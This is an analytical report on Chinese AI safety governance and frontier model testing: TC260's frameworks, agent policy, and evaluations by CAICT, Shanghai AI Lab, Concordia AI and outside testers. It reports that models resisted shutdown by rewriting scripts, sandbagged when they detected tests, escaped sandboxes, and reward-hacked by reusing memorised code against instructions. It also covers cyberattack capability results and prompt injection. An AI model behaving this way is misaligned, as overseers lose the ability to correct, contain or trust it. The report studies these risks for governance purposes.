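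The earliest of these texts, TC260's February 2024 technical document, was more closely tied to the filing process than any of the frameworks. In its general provisions, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

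The provision is worded as a duty but gives companies nothing to measure. The assessment chapter has sections on training data, generated content and refusals, but none on long-term risks. A company could truthfully report that it was paying close attention to self-replication without testing for it. Whether the 2025 standard keeps the passage makes little practical difference, because its pass rate is based on 31 risks, none of which explicitly covers weapons, malware or a model escaping control.

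### How the frameworks changed

Under the CAC's guidance, TC260 has published a new version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* during each national cybersecurity week since 2024. The stated purpose of Version 1.0 (2024) was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus at home and abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework a "toolbox" and not a new hard law. Version 2.0 kept the same structure but classified risks more finely, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the drafters of Version 3.0 included the CAC's data and technology centre.

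The drafters' treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024 they treated it as a future scenario. According to a Reuters report in *The Standard*, TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Even this was more than many observers expected from a cybersecurity committee, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called the treatment of frontier risks "substantial".

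Framework 2.0 added the idea that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer write that the framework also proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have circuit breakers or "one-click control" for extreme situations.

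TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes incidents that had already happened. It cites industry reports that some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, that others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and that some broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework lists this behaviour among the flaws of models themselves, alongside hallucination. Its preface adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its development will outrun human prediction and control.

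The drafters concede that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is also a problem for filing, which uses question banks and test accounts, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently with the public.

Framework 2.0 went further on misuse than its predecessor, warning that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from AI systems that can look up documents. It proposed, among other remedies, keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. This would help prevent models from memorising dangerous knowledge, but it would do little to stop them from finding it by searching, which was the route the framework described.

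The 2026 text has a separate section on cyberattacks. An attacker can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language, and defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail. The text also describes an agent that starts a legitimate task, then exceeds its limits and attacks another system without any attacker directing it. This is as much a loss-of-control risk as a misuse risk.

Sheehan and Singer consider Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Framework 2.0 warns that a defect in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models of their own. The only countermeasure it proposes is to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

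Version 3.0 states more directly that other people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph, TC260 also criticises closed models, because one company designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. This balance suits China, whose leading developers publish their models' weights.

TC260's advice on evaluation has also become more specific. In 2025 it called for an "AI safety assessment system" without much detail. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies behind version 3.0, on the new approach. Li says companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. The content of the tests is supposed to change with the technology.

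In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacks, and urgently needs, regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. None of these tests would show whether a model can do something dangerous.

### Risk grades, agents and the sandbox in version 3.0

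The grading system sorts AI uses by risk so that stricter measures apply to the more dangerous ones. The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a Korean commentary, describes five grades, with detailed rules for each industry to come. It presents the grades as new in 2026, but the three factors and the principle of grading date from Framework 2.0.

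The same model could receive a low grade in a recipe app and a high one in a hospital system that adjusts drug doses. Intelligence is only one of the three grading factors, but it is the important one for frontier risks because the legal test for filing does not depend on capability. A very capable unreleased model has no public use and no scale, so its grade would depend on how much weight the graders gave to capability alone.

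The framework for agents is an appendix, and OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. Suppose a company uses an agent for purchasing. The company gives the agent its own identity so that it can trace each action to the agent that took it. The agent gets only the permissions it needs, perhaps to read invoices and prepare orders but not to pay. A human approves high-risk actions, such as large transfers. When the company retires the agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any processes still running. China had already issued a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and the appendix extends such control to the agent's whole life cycle.

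These precautions are sensible against an agent with too much access, and are probably the most useful part of the framework for an ordinary company. They work less well against a highly capable model, because they depend on a permission system that the model might bypass. The models in TC260's examples escaped their test environments by exploiting flaws and faulty settings.

"Sandbox" has two meanings in these documents. Engineers use it for an isolated computer environment, like the ones those models escaped from. A *regulatory* sandbox lets a company try out a new product under official supervision, with some of the usual consequences suspended. TC260 wants regulators to use these sandboxes to leave room for making and correcting mistakes. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 sets entry criteria for different fields and the conditions under which a participant is exempt from liability.

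A regulatory sandbox could let officials see a new kind of system earlier than they do through filing. But its main purpose is to encourage innovation, which the drafters call the first priority of AI governance. Companies that fear punishment for honest mistakes would have the most reason to join, while those with unreleased models that no rule requires them to show anyone would have much less.

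### Agents and the move towards a mandatory standard

Agents became urgent for Chinese regulators early in 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through the country. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the official response. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later, and TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring and removing the software.

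On 8 May, the CAC, the national planning commission and MIIT issued a wider policy, a set of opinions on the use and development of agents, which names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the opinions, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They should also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

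Lawyers writing for Mondaq call the text a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. That fits its form better than Reuters's description of it as rules that "require" things of developers, because it sets out principles, minimum safety demands and a scheme for sorting agents by risk, which other documents would have to turn into duties. It still carries more weight than a TC260 framework, because the agencies that issued it can write binding rules and punish companies.

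"Loss of control" also refers to a less severe problem in this policy than in Framework 1.0. The policy's sense covers an agent that deletes the wrong database, while Framework 1.0 is concerned with AI competing with humanity for power. Being able to stop an agent helps with both problems, but a company could do very well on the first without having looked at the second.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in late July that the authorities had recently approved the project. That week the standards drafters published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex expects the mandatory standard, if adopted, to extend Chinese AI governance beyond content moderation and training data to systems that act on their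 own. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

Much of the drafting on AI safety now goes through the TC260 working group that Zhou Bowen chairs. TC260 set up the group on 20 March 2026. Until then, a special group on emerging technologies had handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The working group's four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, so the standards' drafters include people from the bodies that test models and investigate incidents. CAICT had added frontier risks to its own test framework in February.

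At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for looking into whether countries could recognise one another's evaluation results. TC260's list of priorities, published four days later, was more down to earth:

- classifying AI applications by risk;
- assessing how mature companies' AI security is;
- human-like interactive services;
- agent safety;
- safety guardrails;
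- data security and personal information.

Agents and guardrails are clearly relevant to frontier risks, but no item covers testing models for dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that identifies 11 threats and likewise deals mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report does include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

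### What officials have said

Senior officials now talk publicly about losing control of AI. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

The most specific warning came on 1 September from Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, the regulator that runs the filing system. Wang said that frontier models called for particular vigilance in three respects, which Reuters listed as bypassing sandbox environments, getting round safety boundaries and attacking external production systems. Models had recently done all three. OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese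 company Moonshot, had bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The warning therefore applies to Chinese models as well. Reuters reported no new test or duty accompanying it.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article published on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security in all areas.

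That same week, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might escape human control, and American executives called for slower AI development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a China Daily editorial called the executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". A day later, Guo said that countries must strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and pointed to Framework 3.0 as part of China's own effort, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. Chinese officials accept that AI could escape control, but they reject a slowdown that they think would keep China behind.

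### Preparation for binding rules, or a signal of concern?

One view is that these texts prepare for binding rules. Chinese regulators have worked this way before, as when the technical document of February 2024 became a national standard in little more than a year. Officials now use that standard to judge filings. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that frontier risks appeared in such plans. The mandatory standard on labels followed in March. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks.

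Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its frameworks into binding standards much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. They also read Framework 2.0 as a mainly domestic document, since TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, while the government took a different initiative to the United Nations a week later. A recommended standard can gain force when regulators use it as a benchmark for supervising companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the framework's latest version this way, although it is not mandatory.

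The agent standard is the best evidence for this view. Chinese regulators paid little attention to agents in 2024. By 2026 there was a risk framework for agents, a policy from three agencies, and a project to develop a mandatory standard.

The other view is that the texts express concern while practice still centres on content. The best evidence for this is the 2024 passage on long-term risks. It mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons two and a half years before Framework 3.0, yet these risks still have no threshold or question bank of their own. If mentions in official texts reliably led to requirements, this one should have been the easiest to convert, because companies already used the document for filing.

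The label standard is also weaker evidence than it seems that frameworks lead to binding standards. It came out only two months after TC260's plan, so the drafters must have started well before the plan, and it covers online content, which the CAC has always regulated. TC260 had not updated the plan to reflect Framework 2.0 by the spring of 2026, when Concordia AI was still waiting for a revised version. Enforcement in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned missing filings, missing labels and harmful material.

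The frameworks also cover so many risks that a risk's inclusion is little indication of its priority. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks of the American debate, but also threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", loss of cultural diversity and limits set by carbon neutrality. TC260 even lists foreign export controls on chips among the inherent risks of AI. Other official texts cover AI risks unevenly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a government white paper that links AI to the misuse of chemicals but does not mention AI-driven risks in its nuclear, biological and cyber sections.

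Diplomacy gives officials another reason to publish such documents. Version 3.0 was published with a full English text shortly before Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States, and the foreign ministry cited it the next day. It could still be sincere, since one document can serve domestic and foreign audiences. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda even before the release of Mythos, but officials had not yet made up their minds about it.

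The case for preparation is strong for agents but weak for dangerous capabilities. This may be partly because safeguards on agents are easier to check. An inspector can check whether an agent has its own identity, whether a human approved a payment and whether the off switch works. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would require biologists, confidential questions and a judgement about how much help is too much. TC260 could therefore finish a demanding mandatory standard for agents and still have no test for the 2024 passage on weapons.

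## Who tests advanced models in China and what they have found

Several organisations in China already test models for deception, hacking skills and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, though the filing rules do not require any developer to take part. The main testers are CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute; the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They differ greatly in how much they disclose.

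### What a reader needs in order to judge a test

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "poses a low cyber risk". To judge that claim, a reader needs to know:

- which version of the model the testers used, since a later version may be far more capable;
- what tasks they set, because answering questions about hacking is much easier than breaking into a network;
- how hard they tried to draw out the capability, which researchers call elicitation;
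- what threshold they set, meaning the result that would have counted as dangerous;
- what the result was.

Companies often omit details from their published evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed these evaluations and checked whether the final tests used the same version of the model that the company released. For some companies, it recorded "Not Mentioned".

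Elicitation is the easiest item to overlook. The Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In one hacking test, the model completed 105 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, according to Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor*. A tester who stopped at two hours would have underestimated the model, and one who gave it no tools or only one attempt would probably have underestimated it by more.

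### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. The new version adds agents, safety in sectors such as energy and finance, and a category called frontier safety. Concordia AI says this category includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

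The benchmark had covered some of this before. According to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, earlier topics included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, and found that all fifteen models made things up more than 10% of the time. In all of 2025, CAICT published results only on hallucination and the security of coding models, leaving out the frontier topics.

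The coding tests are the most informative work CAICT has published, though most of the ratings don't name the model. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists one rating of "controllable" risk, three of low, nine of medium and two of high. Only four models got the two best ratings, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. DeepSeek's two models could be the two worst or among the four best, a difference that would matter to a company choosing a coding assistant.

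Concordia AI, summarising what appear to be the same tests, reports that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This finding concerns whether models refuse to help with attacks. A model that doesn't refuse may still be bad at hacking, so the ratings don't show how much damage the two high-risk models could have done.

Other CAICT figures are hard to interpret because they lack a baseline. For example, CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. If this means the rate tripled, it could have gone from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The report doesn't name the model either. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. The testers called this a new type of content security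 risk, which is closer to the concerns of filing than to frontier safety.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, to be followed by certificates and published results. The tests included the security of coding models, the safety of AI smartphones and how far AI can write code on its own. Because the scheme is voluntary, it probably attracts companies that expect to do well. The first results under the new benchmark were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. This suggests that a good score on the content tests used for filing does little to predict an agent's actions.

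The test categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. In the spring, Concordia AI still could not tell when CAICT would test and report on the full range of frontier risks. So CAICT had published category names for deception and loss of control, but no version, task, threshold or result for them under the new benchmark.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

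In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, along with results from its own tests. The framework, since updated to version 2.0, uses two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that developers must not allow, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be deployed with routine monitoring. In the 2025 tests, every recent model was in either the green zone or the yellow zone, which lies between the two lines.

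The thresholds also depend on who might use a model, where, and how well society could cope with the harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that anyone can download. A company can monitor a closed model for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these once it has published the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want open models to have more conservative thresholds for further evaluation before release. A hacking score that might be tolerable for a monitored chatbot could be too high for an open model.

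The laboratory's most detailed recent results are in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update dated 15 February. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI, co-wrote it, so the person in charge of drafting China's AI safety standards knows these tests well. The update covers 13 models available by the end of January 2026, eight of them from Chinese companies. It identifies the exact version of most of them, such as the OpenAI model dated 11 December 2025.

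The 2025 report covered seven areas of risk. The update has new work on five of them and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents.

To measure how much a model could help a human hacker, the team put AI agents in a sealed computer environment and set them "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The agents solved easy and medium challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes. To measure what a model could do on its own, the team expanded a separate set of simulated targets to 32 environments, 17 of them new.

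The other results are more mixed:

- Newer reasoning models were markedly better than earlier ones at changing opinions. A training method reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62%.
- Flawed examples making up only 1–5% of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- Agents that built up their own memory and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection.
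- Agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

This programme does well on the checklist because it names its models, explains its tasks and describes the set-up in which the agents worked. It is weaker on thresholds, because the summary of the 2026 findings describes trends across models without placing each model in a green, yellow or red zone. The summary shows that persuasion has become a greater risk, but not whether any particular model needs stronger safeguards before release.

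The list of 13 models also includes none from DeepSeek, although Liu and colleagues mention it among the developers whose models they selected.

The team also tested the models only after their release, and its results soon became outdated. The Zhipu model it tested was GLM-4.7. By October 2026, tests by an outside company had shown that the successor, GLM-5.3, could carry an attack through several stages and repair its own scripts when they failed. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved. But the inability to recover from errors, which the laboratory had called a significant limit in February, no longer gave much reassurance.

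### Concordia's risk indices

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to track such changes. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It dealt with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

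The calculation starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do, such as exploiting a software flaw or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and contribute to a capability score. Others measure whether it behaves safely, for example by refusing harmful requests, and contribute to a safety score. The risk index for each area reflects both scores, so it rises if a model becomes more capable or less safe. A model that gets much better at biology but refuses harmful requests as often as before would have a higher biological risk index. Concordia also identifies models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these are reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

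Because an index of this kind has no natural unit, a score twice as high does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is twice as likely. The score also depends on which benchmarks Concordia chooses and how it weights them. The index is better for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is too dangerous to release.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Because these are cumulative maximums, they cannot fall even if every developer improves its safeguards, so the results for individual model families are more informative. The GPT and Claude families stayed at a low index throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in three of the four areas, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risks.

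The scores behind the indices are easier to interpret:

| What Concordia measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year |
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | Best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| Finding errors in biological protocols | Four models did better than human experts |
| Refusing harmful biology questions (one of two tests) | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
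| Resisting 31 known ways round safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 |
| Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The most worrying result is that models combined expert-level troubleshooting with weak refusals. This applied to models from many developers, not only Chinese ones, and open-weight models did about as well on safety overall as closed ones.

Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. By then, safeguards against misuse had improved, but loss-of-control safety had not. On 19 July, it launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the headline of the August update in Concordia's *AI Safety in China*, risk indices had risen "severalfold" and multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

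A severalfold rise is far larger than the 17–50% in the first report. Part of the increase is probably real, since hacking skills in particular improved very quickly in 2026. But a new version of the platform may also use new benchmarks or weights, and the old and new figures are comparable only if Concordia rescored the older models in the same way. The added threshold is welcome because knowing whether a model has crossed it is more useful to a regulator than knowing that an index has reached another high.

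The platform relies on standard benchmarks, so it can compare many models with little work. But benchmarks will usually draw out less of what a model can do than specialists would by testing it for weeks. Developers may also have trained their models on public benchmark questions. Concordia helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework and, with Z.ai, the one for open-weight models. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means some of the people who grade the models also work with the companies and laboratories that build them.

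### An association without a laboratory

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test advanced models. China's nearest counterpart in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international AI discussions, including those with the foreign institutes. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

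The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and published its method and margins of error. CAISI also wrote its own software-engineering test so that no model could have seen the questions in training. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on that test than Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CnAISDA, by contrast, has mostly brought people together. It hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the session that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

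A coalition can still be useful because some of its members know how to test models. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap, in both China and the United States, between the bodies that understand evaluation best and those with authority. In China, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory can test a model but cannot stop its release. The CAC, which can stop a public service, does not include comparable tests in its published filing requirements.

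### What developers promise and disclose

Chinese developers have made several rounds of voluntary commitments. At the 2025 World AI Conference, companies repeated earlier commitments linked to CAICT, this time under CnAISDA's name and with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek did not join that second round. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on agent safety.

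AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance among signatories elsewhere was also uneven.

The broadest comparison of what companies disclose is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, using absolute standards and choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety.

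| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest overall) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (lowest overall) | F | F | F | F |

Risk assessment is the area closest to frontier evaluation. Its six indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, how well testers draw out a model's abilities, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and testing by outsiders before release. All three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral failed, and the best grade any company received was a C+. On current harms, which include scores on public safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta.

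An F in this index does not prove that a company runs no tests, because the panel could grade only what it could see. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire. The panel also noted that none of the three had published a safety framework, and that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. It gave some credit to Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and to Z.ai for preparing for incidents.

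Z.ai is perhaps the most interesting case, because it can be very open when it wants to be. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model, explains how the company redesigned its training system to keep its processors busy. The model card for *GLM-5.3* lists the settings for individual coding tests and explains where Z.ai replaced a benchmark's checks against cheating because they had rejected valid answers. These details would give an outsider a good start on repeating the tests.

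Z.ai also published results on hacking for GLM-5.3 and held back the model's weights for about two weeks because of the cyber risk. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 that lacks the usual cyber safeguards and is available only to verified organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing a known vulnerability) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
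| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed within two hours) | 29 | 105 | 181 |

GLM-5.3 matched the restricted American model at showing that a flaw exists but was well behind at turning flaws into attacks. More strikingly, it could complete more than three times as many attacks as GLM-5.2. Both GLM models have the same base, and Z.ai attributes the whole gain to about a month of further training, which deliberately included practice at finding vulnerabilities. The company had not expected the skill to grow so fast. A regulator who had examined GLM-5.2 and treated its successor as a routine update would have missed this increase.

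These figures include the version, the tasks, some idea of the effort and the result. There was no public threshold to compare them with, because Z.ai had not published a framework setting out what score would be too high. Z.ai also did not disclose the model's knowledge cutoff (the date of its latest training data), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The cutoff matters for a test such as CyberGym, which uses known vulnerabilities, because a model that had read about a flaw during training might answer correctly more from memory than from skill.

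In November Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework for open-weight models. It adopts the Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines, so outsiders now have at least a common standard for judging Z.ai's next release. But it is guidance for developers in general and doesn't by itself commit Z.ai to a particular cut-off.

### What outsiders have found

Much of the detailed public evidence on the dangers of Chinese models comes from abroad. This is possible because anyone can download an open-weight model, the exact one the public uses, and test it without the developer's permission.

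The security company Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated cyberattacks based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result so far for an open-weight model. It used a foothold in one application to reach internal services and coordinated its work across several machines. It refused none of the tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

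"At least once" measures whether a model can succeed, not how often it does. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty counts the same as one that succeeds every time. One success may be enough for a criminal who can run the model repeatedly at low cost, but the success rate would be more useful to a company that wants to know how much a typical attacker would gain.

In another test by Irregular, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that it remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, a problem that also affects many of the results above. In some of these runs the memory gave an early clue, while in others it only supported what the model had already found, so the 80% can't simply be subtracted from its score. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, since the code is already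 in the model. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models.

The researchers then explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers, so a tester who marked only the answers would have given it full credit. The researchers regarded the behavior as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that the test depends on.

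Anthropic's tests make GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than Z.ai's own tests do. Anthropic found that the model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, while Z.ai's figures show a much wider gap in attack skills. The Straits Times doesn't specify which version of Mythos Anthropic used, so the two comparisons may not involve the same model, and the tasks may also have differed. Anthropic also found that relatively simple techniques could get round GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to models with such attack skills, so its findings are worth checking against other sources. NIST, the American standards institute that CAISI belongs to, partly supports them. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

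Evidence is more scattered on how Chinese models behave when nobody has asked them to attack anything. In September 2026 Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents powered by Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own, unlike some agents at American companies. The number of studies doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because researchers are more likely to publish a test that finds deception than one that finds none.

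American developers often let outsiders test for deceptive behaviour before release. Apollo Research specialises in such tests, and its *Scheming research* lists the assessments it made for developers' model reports between August 2024 and July 2026. All were of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and several used pre-release versions. Irregular, by contrast, tested GLM-5.3 after Z.ai had published the weights and could no longer recall them.

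## Why little frontier testing is made public

Disclosure to officials is separate from disclosure to the public, and a country can have a lot of one and very little of the other. A Chinese developer could test a new model thoroughly and show every result to the CAC without publishing any of them. It could also publish all its results while sending the CAC only the usual filing documents.

Filing test results with a regulator and publishing them also serve different purposes. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and reports that it can't. An official who reads the report can hold up the filing, but may not know enough biology to notice that the test was too weak to support that conclusion. If the company publishes the report, a university biologist can point out the mistake, but can't delay the launch. Publication also lets people see what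 the regulator allowed and judge its decisions. Some details should still stay private, such as laboratory steps that the model got right.

The published requirements give little reason to think that Chinese officials have many frontier evaluations that the public can't see. The self-assessment in a filing mostly covers training data and prohibited content. The Future of Life Institute, which reviewed Chinese law for its 2026 index, found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. Companies may tell officials more in private, but if they don't, officials know little more than the public does about what harm these models could do if misused.

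### What China and Britain publish

Pi and colleagues (2026) compare China's algorithm register with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. They read the rules, official explanations and submission templates in both countries and analysed the public entries. They compared the systems by purpose, legal basis, coverage, required information, and how officials publish and update that information.

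| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems | Companies' public-facing services | Tools used by central government and some other public bodies |
| Entries | 5,822 by November 2025 | Roughly 80 by 2025 |
| Published information | Algorithm's name and type, company, product, main purpose, filing number | An overview, plus details of how the tool works, its impact and measures to reduce risk |
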